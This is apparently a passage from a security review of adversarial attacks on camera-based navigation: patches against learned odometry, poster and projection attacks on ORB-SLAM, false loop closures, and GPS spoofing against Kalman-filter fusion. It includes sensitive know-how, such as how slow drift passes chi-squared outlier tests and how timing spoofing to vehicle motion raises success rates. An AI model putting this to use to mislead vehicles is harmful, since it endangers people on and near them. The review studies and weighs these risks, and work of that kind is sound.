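In *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer*, Song, Luo and colleagues (2026) attacked VGGT, which predicts 3D points and camera poses directly from images. With full access to the network, they looked for faint changes to the images that would pull all the predicted 3D points towards a single spot. They measured the damage with the Chamfer distance between the set of points predicted from the clean images and the set predicted from the altered ones. This metric averages the distance from each point to its nearest neighbour in the other set.

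| Change to the images | Single photographs (COCO) | Eight views of an object (CO3D) |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.534 | 0.671 |
| One universal change | 0.565 | 0.671 |
| Change fitted to each input in 20 steps | 1.535 | 1.958 |
| Change produced by a trained network | 1.566 | 2.011 |

The fitted changes did almost three times as much damage as noise, while the universal change did at most about 10% more damage than noise in any of the tests.

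Song and colleagues attribute this failure to a lack of coordination between views, since a fixed change can't adapt to what each camera sees. That can't be the whole explanation, because the universal change also failed on single photographs, where there is only one view. A better search might find a stronger universal change.

This result is weak evidence of how VGGT would respond to a patch. The universal change had to be faint and work on unrelated scenes, while the 2022 patch could use the full range from black to white and only had to work on one wall. Optical flow networks also resisted faint universal changes, but some were still vulnerable to patches.

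VGGT's camera poses also got worse, although the search targeted only the 3D points. Song and colleagues think this happened because all of VGGT's outputs depend on the same internal features. They plot the pose errors for 100 scenes of everyday objects, so the study does not show how far a vehicle's estimated path would drift.

In *Kaleidoscopic Background Attack* (2025), Ding, Yu and colleagues tested a static printed pattern on DUSt3R, though not for navigation. They placed a printed disc under an object and photographed the object from several sides. The disc consists of identical wedges, so the background looks much the same from different directions. DUSt3R then estimated similar camera poses for views that were far apart.

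Slices cut from a photograph of an ordinary desktop were enough to disturb the pose estimates. Ding and colleagues strengthened the effect by optimising the slice against DUSt3R, using random objects, surroundings and viewpoints. They report that the resulting disc also disrupted other pose-estimation models and that the attack worked in print. Their work is therefore the closest thing to a physical patch test on a modern learned system.

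However, the attack works only if the software compares views from very different angles. A disc with six slices looks the same again only after the camera moves 60° around it. A drone that circles the disc at 30° per second moves just 1° between video frames, so its software should have little trouble telling the slices apart. The pattern could matter more for loop closure, which compares views recorded far apart in time. Ding and colleagues also assume that the disc fills most of the background, which is easier to arrange on a table than in a street.

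### A neural feature detector in a classical system

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* reports the closest test on a complete navigation system with a learned part. Gkeka, Sun and colleagues attacked GCN-SLAM, in which a neural network picks out distinctive points in each image and describes them. The rest comes from ORB-SLAM2, classical software that matches the points, calculates the path and closes loops.

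They computed image changes that would raise the error of an ordinary image classifier, without using the target network, then fed the altered images to GCN-SLAM. The test data were five indoor recordings from the TUM dataset, made with a camera that also measures depth. The next table gives the results when each colour value could change by up to 10% of its range, compared with about 6% in the strongest attack by Chawla and colleagues.

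| Recording | Position error, clean | Position error, attacked | Frames without tracking, clean | Frames without tracking, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fr1_360 | 0.21 m | 0.39 m | 0% | 75.8% |
| fr1_floor | 0.33 m | 0.47 m | 14.0% | 26.8% |
| fr1_desk | 0.02 m | 0.04 m | 0% | 0% |
| fr1_desk2 | 0.04 m | 0.07 m | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| fr1_room | 0.16 m | 0.63 m | 0% | 38.5% |

The main effect on two of the recordings was loss of tracking. For frames without an estimate, Gkeka and colleagues reused the last known pose, so part of the position error is the distance the camera moved after tracking stopped. Altering the depth images prevented the system from estimating any poses at all.

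Gkeka and colleagues explain that the changes scatter the detected points differently in every frame, which makes the points hard to match. But random noise of the same strength might do this too, and they do not report testing it. Three different classifiers produced almost the same results, which is consistent with the amount of noise mattering more than its exact pattern. Without a random-noise control, it is hard to tell how much of the damage is due to the adversarial pattern.

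The results are also erratic, and larger changes sometimes did less harm. When Gkeka and colleagues altered only the areas around detected objects in fr1_desk2, 92% of frames went untracked with the change limited to 0.5% of the range, but none did at 5%. On fr1_360, 76% went untracked at 15%, but none at 30%. These jumps suggest that chance strongly affects whether the system keeps tracking.

The same kind of image change disrupted DXSLAM, another system with a neural feature detector. On the fr1_360 recording, the share of untracked frames rose from 9% to 96% when pixel values could change by up to 5%. But even without an attack, DXSLAM lost track in more than half the frames of three other recordings.

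These experiments show that replacing a classical feature detector with a neural one does not make a SLAM system immune to image changes. They provide much less evidence about patches, because the attacker altered the camera feed and could use a new pattern for every frame.

### Posters against classical SLAM

Classical systems have no trained network for an attacker to differentiate, but a misleading pattern can still make them match points incorrectly. In *Adversary is on the Road*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) placed a pattern of nearly identical dots beside a road and drove past it with ORB-SLAM2 running. The software correctly matched points outside the pattern but mismatched those inside it, even though it used RANSAC to reject bad matches.

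A repeated pattern could plausibly defeat RANSAC by producing wrong matches that are consistent with one another. If the software matches every dot in a regular row to its neighbour, all the errors are one spacing long and point the same way. This is the aperture problem, which also caused errors in the optical flow network FlowNetC.

Chen and colleagues hid a misleading pattern in advertising posters. They tested the attack on vehicles, robots and four public datasets, and report localisation errors of up to 713%. This figure presumably compares the error with and without the patch, in which case a system that is normally off by 1 metre would be off by roughly 7 or 8 metres. It is the maximum over their tests, and the typical effect may have been much smaller.

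Chen and colleagues assume what they call a grey-box attacker, who knows which SLAM program the vehicle uses but not the internal details of the victim's system. The attacker can also buy or rent the same hardware to film the site beforehand. In practice this may be a lot of knowledge, because programs such as ORB-SLAM2 are open source and anyone can study how they select and match points.

Chen and colleagues tuned the patch to footage of the chosen site and meant it to be harmless elsewhere, so it is not universal across places. But their study includes real vehicles and patterns that people might take for ordinary advertisements, and in this respect it is stronger than the 2022 one. It shows that static patterns can disturb classical systems outside simulation, though they do this by causing false matches between points rather than by exploiting a trained motion network.

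### Why a small patch may have little influence

Xu, Deng and colleagues, in *Controllable Spoofing Attacks on Visual SLAM in Robotic Vehicles*, are less impressed by patches. They argue that classical systems often discard many of the misleading points when these are concentrated in one patch. Three steps in the software are responsible:

- **Spreading.** The software divides the image into regions and takes points from all of them, so one busy surface can't supply most of the points.
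- **Consistency of matches.** It groups the matches by a shared property, such as how far each point appears to have rotated, and drops those outside the main groups.
- **Outlier filtering.** When it calculates the pose, it removes points that disagree strongly with the majority.

Spreading the points evenly across the image limits a poster's influence. For example, suppose the software keeps 1,000 points per image, and a poster that fills 5% of the image contains 2,000 sharp corners. If the software kept only the sharpest corners, the poster could supply all 1,000 points. With even spreading, it supplies about 50, and the other 950 fit the true motion. Even if all 50 fit the same false motion, they are far too few to outweigh the rest.

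This is a serious objection to simple patches. Adding detail to the pattern doesn't help once the poster has its full share of points, so the attacker needs a larger surface, several surfaces, or a scene with little else in it. If the rest of the image is mostly sky and smooth road, with only 100 usable points, the poster's 50 make up a third of the total. Chen and colleagues also describe scenes with sparse texture as especially vulnerable, so the two papers may disagree less than they seem to.

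TartanVO has neither a spreading step nor an explicit outlier filter, which may be one reason a single patch affected it so much. DPVO picks its image squares at random, which similarly spreads them out, and DROID-SLAM uses matches from the whole image. A small patch might therefore affect them less than it affected TartanVO, unless it also distorted their learned confidence weights.

Xu and colleagues try to get around these limits with their SLAMTricker framework. It searches recorded images of a route for moments when the estimate is easy to disturb, then computes objects or patterns for those moments. Unlike the 2022 patch, the attack targets a chosen position.

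The attack was tested on ORB-SLAM2, ORB-SLAM3 and DynaSLAM, a version of ORB-SLAM2 that handles moving objects better, and on a physical robot. The reported effects were wrong poses, failures to regain position, damaged maps and false loop closures, with a higher success rate than earlier attacks. The protections in classical SLAM can therefore be overcome, but the attacker needs more information about the route than someone who puts up a universal patch.

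Classical SLAM can also correct some earlier errors because, as Xu and colleagues point out, it keeps adjusting recent poses and map points together. TartanVO never revises its earlier estimates, so an attacker has one less obstacle.

### False loop closures

Attackers can also target the map in a SLAM system, which plain odometry doesn't have. Ikram and colleagues attacked this map in *Perceptual Aliasing++* (2022). "Perceptual aliasing" means two different places look alike to the software, which can trigger a false loop closure.

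Xu and colleagues produced the same kind of failure in a preliminary test on recorded KITTI drives, using patches from earlier work. They inserted the patches at two places. The system detected a false loop closure at an intersection, moved the vehicle's estimated position to the other place, and added many wrong points to its map.

A false loop closure, in which the software mistakes one place for another, can cause a far larger error than misjudging individual steps. If the two places are 300 metres apart, accepting the match moves the estimate by about 300 metres at once and bends the recorded route to fit. The software normally checks whether the matched points fit a single camera movement before it accepts a closure, but two copies of the same flat poster can pass that check because they have the same shape.

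The attack needs no gradient or trained network, but the vehicle has to pass patterns in two places. Xu and colleagues consider the conspicuous patches from their preliminary test impractical in the real world.

*Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (2025) deals with the component that recognises places. Its experiments test the effects of corrupting the numerical description of an image, either throughout or in one block. Because they alter this description directly, they do not test whether a printed pattern could corrupt it.

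TartanVO and DPVO do not close loops, so an attack that causes false loop closures can't affect them. DROID-SLAM and MASt3R-SLAM do, and MASt3R-SLAM has accepted a false match between two views of Venice with no attacker involved. False closures may therefore be a more promising attack on these systems than the 2022 method, but this is speculation because nobody has tried it.

### Moving images

Other attacks use moving images, which can cause errors even when the software matches every point correctly. Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues describe one such attack, which they call Phantom Path, in *Evaluating the End-to-End Impact of False Localization Attacks on vSLAM-Based Autonomous Drones* (2025). They projected patterns that drifted steadily in one direction and filmed them with a stationary camera. ORB-SLAM3 treated the drifting pattern as a fixed part of the scene and therefore estimated that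 the camera was moving.

After 30 seconds, ORB-SLAM3's estimate of the motionless camera's position had shifted by up to 252 metres. That distance is hard to take literally because it implies a speed of 8.4 metres per second. The screen was only about a metre wide, and a camera moving that fast would pass it in about four video frames. If ORB-SLAM3 was using a single camera without depth readings, its scale was arbitrary and its "metres" need not be real metres. The finding that the camera appeared to travel steadily and far is more reliable.

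In simulation, the effect depended on how much of the camera's view the screen filled. With a cloud-like black-and-white pattern, the shift was 81 metres at 54% coverage but 13 metres at 46%, where ORB-SLAM3 also lost track. Ebine and colleagues conclude that the attack may weaken below about 50% coverage.

This fits the way the software works, which tends to choose the motion that matches the most points. The points on the screen all match one false motion, while those around it match the true one. The limit is only approximate, because another pattern still shifted the estimate by 93 metres at 46% coverage, and its effect collapsed only at 39%.

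In the tests with a real projector, moving the screen from 0.8 to 1.3 metres away reduced the shift by between a third and a half, depending on the pattern and the light. The shift did not collapse as it had in simulation, which Ebine and colleagues attribute to the screen filling more of the real camera's view than of the simulated one. The attack worked in daylight and at night.

The researchers chose the cloud-like pattern because a standard corner detector found the most corners in it, about 10 million over 900 frames compared with 1.4 million for an artistic pattern. Yet the artistic pattern caused the largest shift in the real tests, so corner count is a poor predictor of how well a pattern works. With a checkerboard, the detector found no corners and ORB-SLAM3 usually failed to start.

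The moving patch of Zhang and Mori works on the same principle, and their 2025 poster reports serious deviations in simulation.

Attacks with moving images are weak evidence of what a printed poster can do. Moving images produce false motion directly, need equipment on site, and had to fill a large part of the view in Ebine and colleagues' tests. The stationary 2022 patch more than doubled TartanVO's error at 22% coverage. The systems and tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast is consistent with TartanVO being easier to mislead.

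### Drifting or losing track

An attack can make a localisation system stop producing positions or make it produce wrong ones. Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026), in *Failure or Drift?*, studied this difference by running ORB-SLAM2, DPVO and DROID-SLAM on versions of one KITTI drive altered with bad weather, blur and noise rather than deliberate attacks.

ORB-SLAM2 returned a usable path in 62 of 101 attempts. It never returned one with snow or with two kinds of noise. DPVO and DROID-SLAM returned a path every time, but their average position errors often exceeded 100 metres when the alterations imitated effects such as fog and rain in the 3D scene.

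Some of that error was present even without bad conditions. On clean KITTI drives, the median error was 65 metres for DPVO and 82 metres for DROID-SLAM, compared with 8 metres for ORB-SLAM2. Heavier rain did not consistently increase the error, and DROID-SLAM's fell from 112 metres in the lightest rain to 88 metres in the heaviest. The evidence that the learned systems keep running is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much drift the corruption adds.

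Not every classical system stops when conditions get bad. In *SLAM Adversarial Lab*, Hefny, Dantu and Ko (2026) tested seven systems under adverse conditions, which is what "adversarial" means in the title. They added artificial night and fog to a short, 200-frame KITTI recording. When they reduced visibility from 24 to 21 metres, ORB-SLAM3's error jumped from 0.3 to 28 metres, but it still returned a path. It lost track completely only in thicker fog.

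Learned systems also differed in how much their accuracy dropped. On an indoor recording with a simulated cracked lens, MASt3R-SLAM's error rose from 1.7 to 8.8 centimetres at the worst setting, while DROID-SLAM's stayed at about 11. MASt3R-SLAM's worst result was still more accurate than DROID-SLAM's result without the crack.

GCN-SLAM lost track in many frames even though it has a neural feature detector. Its matching and pose calculation come from ORB-SLAM2, which needs enough consistent matches to continue. Whether a system stops or drifts therefore seems to depend less on whether it contains a neural network than on whether it has a rule for when to stop tracking. TartanVO calculates a motion for any two images, however bad they are, so a patch can make its estimates wrong but can't make it lose track.

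Losing track is much easier to notice than drift because the positions stop, and the vehicle can then try to recover or switch to another sensor. A drifting system keeps delivering plausible positions, and Thomas and colleagues warn that the planning and control software may accept them without an alert. DPVO and DROID-SLAM calculate confidence weights for individual matches, but training does not make these a reliable estimate of the probability that the whole path is right. A false loop closure may be easier to spot than slow drift, because the estimate jumps farther than the vehicle could have moved.

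Loss of tracking may be enough for an attacker who only wants to stop a drone, but silent drift is more useful for leading it astray. Ebine and colleagues therefore designed their patterns to avoid loss of tracking. The weather tests show that learned systems can drift silently, but not that a patch can cause this.

The table compares the attacks with the original patch test on TartanVO. It leaves out the weather and camera-fault tests, which had no attacker.

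| System and study | Learned or classical | Passive or active | Attacker's knowledge | Coverage | Result | Real-world test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TartanVO, Nemcovsky and colleagues | learned | passive patch | full | 22% on average | 2.37 times the clean error from new starting points | no printed patch; pattern inserted into real footage |
| VGGT, Song and colleagues | learned | altered image files | full | whole image | universal change little better than noise; fitted changes almost three times as damaging | no |
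| DUSt3R and other models, Ding and colleagues | learned | passive printed disc | full for DUSt3R, transfer to the others | most of the background | similar poses for very different views | yes, on tabletop scenes |
| GCN-SLAM, Gkeka and colleagues | neural detector, classical remainder | altered camera feed | none of the target network | whole image, or areas around objects | tracking lost in up to 76% of frames at a 10% limit | no, recorded data |
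| ORB-SLAM2 and related systems, Chen and colleagues | classical | passive posters | which program the victim uses; footage of the site | part of the view, as posters | errors of up to 713% | yes, vehicles and robots |
| ORB-SLAM2, ORB-SLAM3 and DynaSLAM, Xu and colleagues | classical | objects or patterns placed in the scene | how the software works; footage of the route | selected parts of the scene | chosen pose errors, damaged maps, false loop closures | yes, a robot |
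| ORB-SLAM3, Ebine and colleagues | classical | active projection | which program the victim uses; the planned route | 39% to the full view in simulation | estimate shifted by up to 252 m with a motionless camera | yes, projector and camera |

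## Whether a misled camera means a lost vehicle

In the closed-loop test by Nemcovsky and colleagues, the steering software had nothing but TartanVO's estimate to go on. Most real vehicles carry other sensors, and many carry a map. For a patch to leave such a vehicle lost, six things have to be true:

1. The vehicle loses satellite positioning.
2. It then relies on visual odometry, of a kind that the patch can mislead.
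3. The patch fills enough of the camera's view for long enough.
4. The false motion passes the software's consistency checks.
5. No position fix, compass or landmark corrects the error in time.
6. The controller acts on the wrong estimate.

These six depend on each other, so their separate probabilities can't simply be multiplied. Losing satellite positioning makes a vehicle rely more on its camera and also removes the usual source of corrections. On the other hand, a patch that stays in view for only a second has to cause a large error quickly, and large sudden errors are the easiest to detect.

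### How often satellite positioning fails

The best figures on satellite navigation outages come from airliners. *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airline trade association IATA, reports that aircraft lost GPS 28.1 times per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. Aircraft record these losses automatically, so the count does not depend on pilots filing reports. Aviación al Día's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026), a trade-press summary of IATA's yearly accident figures, gives increases since 2023 of 67% for jamming events and 193% for spoofing.

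In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found a significant number of outages in which an aircraft's receiver took more than 30 minutes to recover from interference.

GPS interference also happens far from any front line. In late 2026, EASA's 30-day table listed 49 affected regions of airspace, including those of Helsinki, Warsaw, Delhi and Bangkok. EASA looks for regions where many aircraft report poor position quality after reporting good quality earlier in the flight, so the table shows probable interference rather than confirmed attacks. According to UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Interference in European Skies* (2025), six European states reported almost 123,000 affected flights to the UN's aviation body.

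These figures do not carry over directly to drones and cars. An airliner at cruising height has a clear line of sight to transmitters hundreds of kilometres away, while buildings and hills shield a vehicle near the ground from most of them. But buildings also block satellite signals, and a warehouse robot never has a signal.

So the first premise often holds, but someone who puts up a poster usually can't control when it does. The attacker can wait for an outage or choose a place where reception is always poor. Causing an outage takes a radio transmitter, which makes the attack much more complicated. If an attacker can spoof the satellite signal undetected, the vehicle may never fall back on its camera, and the patch is unnecessary.

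### What vehicles use instead

Camera navigation without GPS is moving from research into use. In October 2026, the US Navy's Naval Air Warfare Center Aircraft Division described a drone that flew mission tasks and landed on a pitching ship without GPS or a pilot's control. According to the division's account, published in Eurasia Review as *US Navy Demonstrates Successful Drone Ship Landing Without GPS*, the drone used commercial-standard cameras, motion sensors and onboard software that recognises the ship's shape and predicts how the deck will move. Initial flight tests are complete, and operational testing comes next.

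Drift matters on the flight to the ship but has little effect on the landing, when the ship is in the camera's view and the software can steer relative to it. The Navy's account leaves out how the drone tracks its position over open water.

The Spanish company UAV Navigation-Grupo Oesía sells a system that uses visual odometry. Its announcement, *UAV Navigation-Grupo Oesía Enhances its VNS01 Visual Navigation System* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026), describes two additions that provide absolute positions. One matches camera images to stored satellite pictures using features such as roads, rivers and coastlines. The other compares measured heights with a stored elevation map.

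Neither account says whether the systems use learned visual odometry or, if they do, whether the network resembles TartanVO. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the 2022 result applies to these systems. The missing detail also makes a white-box attack harder.

Published designs for self-driving cars depend less on visual odometry. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) reviewed 18 positioning designs from leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019 and found that 14 used a Kalman filter to combine sensor data. The design they studied most closely, from Baidu's Apollo driving system, uses GPS, inertial sensors and a lidar (a laser scanner) whose scans it matches to a detailed map. It has no visual odometry that a poster could mislead. Newer cars may use their cameras more, but a car that can match lidar scans to a map does not depend on one camera to find its position.

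Drones are a better example, since weight and battery life limit what they can carry. Ebine and colleagues make this point about lidar. However, they doubt that outdoor drones rely on ORB-SLAM3, because its accuracy drops outdoors.

### How long a patch stays in view

The universal patch of 2022 more than doubled the error when it filled 22% of the image, but added only a fifth when it filled 7.5%. The camera's geometry shows how close a vehicle must come to reach those figures. An 80-degree lens takes in a width of 2·d·tan 40°, or about 1.68·d, at distance d. With an image of 640 by 448 pixels, the height is 0.7 times the width. The area in view is therefore about 1.97·d², and a surface of area A that faces the camera fills a share of

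coverage = A / (1.97·d²)

For the 30-metre square at 50 metres, this gives 900 / 4,930, or 18%, which matches the lowest coverage that Nemcovsky and colleagues report.

Few attackers have a surface 30 metres square. A billboard of 6 by 3 metres fills 7.5% of the image at 11 metres and 22% at 6.4 metres. A drone flying straight at it at 5 metres per second covers the 4.6 metres between those points in less than a second. The table gives the same calculation for other cases. All of these times are calculated, not measured, and assume that the vehicle heads straight for the surface.

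| Surface and vehicle | Distance at 7.5% | Distance at 22% | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 3 m billboard, drone at 5 m/s | 11 m | 6.4 m | 0.9 s |
| The same, with a 40° lens | 25 m | 15 m | 2.1 s |
| The same billboard, car at 50 km/h, 80° lens | 11 m | 6.4 m | 0.3 s |
| 2 × 1.5 m poster, indoor robot at 1 m/s | 4.5 m | 2.6 m | 1.9 s |

In the 2022 simulations, the drones flew for two seconds with the patch always covering more than 18% of the camera image. A drone would have to fly at about 0.7 metres per second, a slow walking pace, to get the same exposure from the billboard.

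A surface beside the route gives even less exposure. Suppose the billboard runs parallel to the drone's path, 5 metres to one side, and the camera faces forward. The board looks foreshortened from a distance and leaves the image as the drone draws level. It never fills more than about 8% of the image and stays above 7.5% for about a quarter of a second.

At high altitude, the difficulty for an attacker is the size of the patch. A camera looking straight down from 100 metres sees almost 20,000 square metres, so a patch on the ground would have to be a 38-metre square to fill 7.5% of the image and a 66-metre square to fill 22%.

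Coverage is only a rough guide, because another network might react to smaller patches or hardly react at all. But if TartanVO is typical, a moving vehicle outdoors will usually be strongly exposed to a patch the size of an ordinary billboard for about a second.

A patch can't shift the estimated position far in one second. The drone in the first row travels 4.6 metres in that time, and if its software knows the true length of each step, the patch can't move the estimate by more than twice that distance. In the held-out tests, the patch added about 3.5 metres of error over 10 metres of flight. A wrong heading could do more harm, because the sideways error keeps growing after the patch is out of sight.

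### Why a filter catches jumps better than slow drift

A Kalman filter predicts the vehicle's state, compares the prediction with a new measurement, and moves its estimate part of the way towards that measurement. The difference between the two is called the *innovation*. For a vehicle on a straight track, with only its position to estimate, the calculation is short:

innovation: ν = z − x

expected variance of the innovation: S = P + R

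weight: K = P / S

new estimate: x + K·ν

Here x is the predicted position and z the measured one. P and R are the variances (squared standard deviations) that the filter assigns to the prediction and the measurement. The filter follows the measurement more closely when the prediction is less certain.

Before it uses a measurement, the filter usually checks whether the innovation is too large to be plausible. Shen and colleagues describe the most common check, the chi-squared test, which treats a measurement as an outlier if

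ν² / S > 3.841

A sound measurement exceeds this limit by chance about once in 20 times.

Suppose the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres and the measurement has one of 0.4 metres. Then the innovation variance S is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, and the Kalman gain K is 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36. A false measurement 2 metres from the prediction scores 2² / 0.25 = 16, which is above the threshold of 3.84, so the filter rejects it. The filter accepts any measurement within 0.98 metres of the prediction, including a false one.

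If the false measurement instead moves away by another 0.2 metres at each update, and P stays the same, the estimate follows it, so each prediction already contains most of the earlier error. The innovation settles at 0.2 / 0.36, or 0.56 metres, and the test value at about 1.2, so every measurement passes. After 50 updates, the measurement is 10 metres off and the estimate 9.6. The test misses this error because it compares each measurement only with the filter's own prediction, which has become wrong too.

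An attacker gains more from misleading a precise sensor than a noisy one, because the filter gives precise measurements more weight. If the odometry's standard deviation were 2 metres instead of 0.4, errors of almost 4 metres would pass, but each would move the estimate by at most 9 centimetres. At 0.4 metres, a single accepted error could move it by 35 centimetres.

In visual-inertial odometry, the camera measures motion rather than position, and the inertial sensors supply the prediction. Slow errors can get past the filter here too. If the visual estimate contains a false sideways acceleration of 0.02 metres per second squared, the filter can wrongly attribute it to a small accelerometer bias and adjust its bias estimate to fit. The position is then off by 36 metres after a minute, but by less than a centimetre after 0.9 seconds.

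This is a serious difficulty for the patch, because to do harm within a second it has to cause errors that the inertial sensors can contradict. In the earlier example, the estimated direction of travel was 15° off without a patch and 35° off with one. At 5 metres per second, the change adds about 1.6 metres per second of false sideways speed. If that speed had really built up during the 0.9 seconds of exposure, the accelerometer would have measured about 1.7 metres per second squared, ten times the false reading that a 1° error in the estimated tilt would produce. It measured no such acceleration. A false turn of 5° in the same time would imply a turning rate of more than 5° per second, which even a cheap gyroscope would normally contradict.

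If the filter rejects the camera for that second, the position estimate from inertial sensors alone would drift by only about half a centimetre, given the accelerometer error of 0.01 metres per second squared used earlier.

This argument rests only on arithmetic, and nobody appears to have tested the patch against a visual-inertial system. Software can also combine the two sensors badly, for example by weighting the camera so heavily that it discards the accelerometer's readings. The argument is weaker for vehicles that move slowly near a patterned surface, because an error then has more time to build up. But it suggests that the 2022 results, which came from a camera with no inertial sensors, overstate the danger to a vehicle that has them.

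### What GPS spoofing reveals about fused positioning

The direct evidence that a fused system can fail comes from attacks on a different sensor, GPS. Shen and colleagues studied whether false GPS signals could mislead Baidu's Apollo system while its lidar and inertial sensors worked normally. Each second, Apollo's filter takes one GPS position, five lidar positions and 200 inertial readings, and its usual error is about 5 centimetres.

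They first looked for the largest error that spoofing could cause. For each ten-second stretch of a recorded drive, they tried false offsets of up to 10 metres and kept those that pushed the estimate farthest. On an ordinary road, a car needs to be only 0.9 metres off to leave the pavement, but in 76% of the stretches the estimate never moved that far. The outlier test limited the shift from the first false position to about 6 centimetres, and the next five lidar positions removed most of it. With artificial, noise-free sensor data, the estimate never moved by more than 8 centimetres.

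But in 14% of the stretches, the error passed 2 metres and grew exponentially, which Shen and colleagues call the *take-over effect*. The false GPS pulled the estimate so far that the correct lidar positions began to fail the outlier test meant to protect the car, and the filter discarded them. This tended to happen when the filter's position estimate was already uncertain and confidence in the lidar was low, both of which increase the weight of GPS.

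Their attack, FusionRipper, waits for such a moment and then increases the false offset. On six recorded drives, with the best settings for each, it pushed the estimate far enough within two minutes to take the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts and into oncoming traffic in at least 91.3%. When the researchers had to find the settings beforehand, success fell to 84.2% and 80.7%. Shen and colleagues told 29 companies about the problem. According to Synced (2021), 17 began to investigate and one had started work on a fix.

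Shen and colleagues found little link between the take-over effect and the car's own motion. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) disagree in *The Ghost Navigator*. Timing the spoofing to moments when the car was accelerating or cruising fast raised their success rate from 59.5% to 82% for leaving the road and from 45.5% to 73.5% for entering the opposite lane. They tested Apollo, an open-source system called Shenlan and a simulated filter, and report tests on real vehicles. Timing matters because the weight K depends on how the car is moving. According to the paper's project page, the filter gives GPS less weight when the car is standing still or braking.

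Together, these studies disprove the idea that adding sensors is enough. They are weaker evidence about patches, for several reasons.

A GPS spoofer can choose a false position and change it every second, whereas a poster is the same for everyone who passes. A FusionRipper attacker has to follow the car, wait until the filter is vulnerable, and then adapt. A patch takes effect when it comes into view, whether or not the filter is vulnerable at that moment. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the successful attacks also took about 20 seconds on average, much longer than a vehicle takes to pass a billboard. GPS gives an absolute position that the filter is designed to follow over long distances, while visual odometry gives only short steps that can be checked against the inertial sensors.

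The comparison also understates the risk in one respect, because Apollo had a lidar and a map to correct the false GPS. A small drone without satellite positioning may have only a camera and inertial sensors, so once the error has passed the filter, nothing else on board can correct it.

### When nothing corrects the error

Suppose a patch leaves a heading error of 5° and then disappears from view. The odometry works normally from then on, but every later step points 5° to one side. The estimated position is 44 metres off after 500 metres and 87 metres off after one kilometre, by the earlier formula for a constant direction error. Visual-inertial odometry can't find this error by itself.

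A compass can correct the vehicle's heading without relying on GNSS or the camera. However, steel structures and electric motors disturb it, so a few degrees of error often remain. A remaining error of 2° puts the vehicle 35 metres off after a kilometre, on top of any position error that built up before the correction.

A position fix removes the accumulated error too. UAV Navigation-Grupo Oesía claims that its combination of visual odometry, satellite pictures and terrain heights keeps the error to about 30 metres however far the aircraft flies. The claim is for "favorable operational conditions", and Military & Aerospace Electronics printed it without test data. If it holds, a 5° heading error would put the aircraft 30 metres off course after about 340 metres, and map matching would then keep the position error from growing. An error of that size is harmless over farmland but is wider than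 many streets.

A car can check its estimated position against lane markings. In *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) use a camera to find the markings and compare the car's sideways position in the lane with a detailed map. They designed this check to expose false GPS, but it would expose sideways drift from any cause. To keep that drift hidden, a patch on a wall would also have to disturb the lane detector, which is a separate network with a different task.

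Absolute checks can fail. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) targets lidar scan matching itself. That attack needs its own equipment, so an attacker who wanted to mislead both the camera and the lidar would have to run two attacks at once.

More troublingly, the filter may reject a correct fix. Suppose the vehicle is 87 metres off, but its filter still uses a standard deviation of only 10 metres because no fault has been detected. A correct map match arrives with a standard deviation of 15 metres. The test value is 87² / (100 + 225), or about 23, so the filter discards the one measurement that could have helped. This is the take-over effect again, with a map match in place of lidar. A filter with a realistic estimate of its own uncertainty would have accepted the fix.

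The time until the next position fix therefore matters as much as the fix's accuracy. Apollo's lidar corrects the position five times a second, while a drone that can correct its position only when it recognises a river or junction may fly for minutes without a correction.

### When the controller acts on the estimate

Ebine and colleagues gave the clearest demonstration of a controller following false vision when they tested their Phantom Path attack in a simulated flight. The attack used a moving video instead of a static patch and targeted ORB-SLAM3 instead of a learned network, so the test shows how a controller responds to a false estimate, but not whether a poster could cause one.

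The simulated drone started on the floor of a warehouse, facing a screen 60 metres away. Its route was a straight line at a height of 3 metres. The steering software continually compared ORB-SLAM3's estimate of the drone's position with this route and corrected any difference. The video on the screen moved downwards, which made ORB-SLAM3 estimate that the drone was rising, so the software steered it down.

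With the largest screen, 9 metres high and 12 wide, the true path dropped about 70 metres below the starting point (about 60, according to the paper's conclusion). Since the simulated drone had taken off from the floor, it must have flown through it. The figure is therefore better read as a sign that the controller kept commanding a descent than as a real loss of height. A real drone would have crashed after the first 3 metres. Smaller screens caused smaller deviations. ORB-SLAM3 also lost tracking later, when the scene beyond the screen did not match its map.

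The simulation left out much that could have prevented the crash. The drone had no barometer or downward range sensor, either of which would have shown that it was losing height. Its physics were simplified, and Ebine and colleagues write that its steering method is not widely used. They also point out that commercial drones may have filters or extra sensors that reduce the attack's effect. Even without the attack, ORB-SLAM3's position estimate was off by several metres, a large error for a flight at a height of 3 metres.

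The basic mechanism still holds for any vehicle that steers by its estimate. Shen and colleagues assumed that a car would steer to correct the false error, since Apollo corrects its steering 100 times a second. When they included the controller's reactions in their tests, the success rates changed by less than 4%.

A controller will act on a wrong position estimate unless something stops it. Obstacle sensors, for example, may keep a drone from flying into a wall. The drone would then be intact but lost, and how serious that is depends on where it is and how much battery it has left.

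### Cars, drones and indoor robots

The six premises hold to different degrees for different vehicles. The table gives a judgement, based on the evidence and arithmetic above, for typical designs rather than particular products.

| | Self-driving car with lidar map | Drone at 100 m | Drone between buildings | Indoor robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning lost | in tunnels, dense streets or under jamming | mainly under jamming | often | nearly always |
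| Relies on visual odometry | little | between map fixes | heavily | often, along with its wheels |
| Patch in view | a fraction of a second | needs a surface 38 to 66 m across | about a second for a billboard | about two seconds for a poster |
| False motion passes checks | unlikely | untested | untested, but inertial sensors should expose fast errors | untested, but wheel readings should help |
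| No correction in time | unlikely | possible over featureless ground | plausible | less likely in rooms it has mapped |
| Controller acts on it | yes, and under a metre of error is dangerous | yes, but with room to recover | yes, with walls nearby | yes, usually at walking speed |

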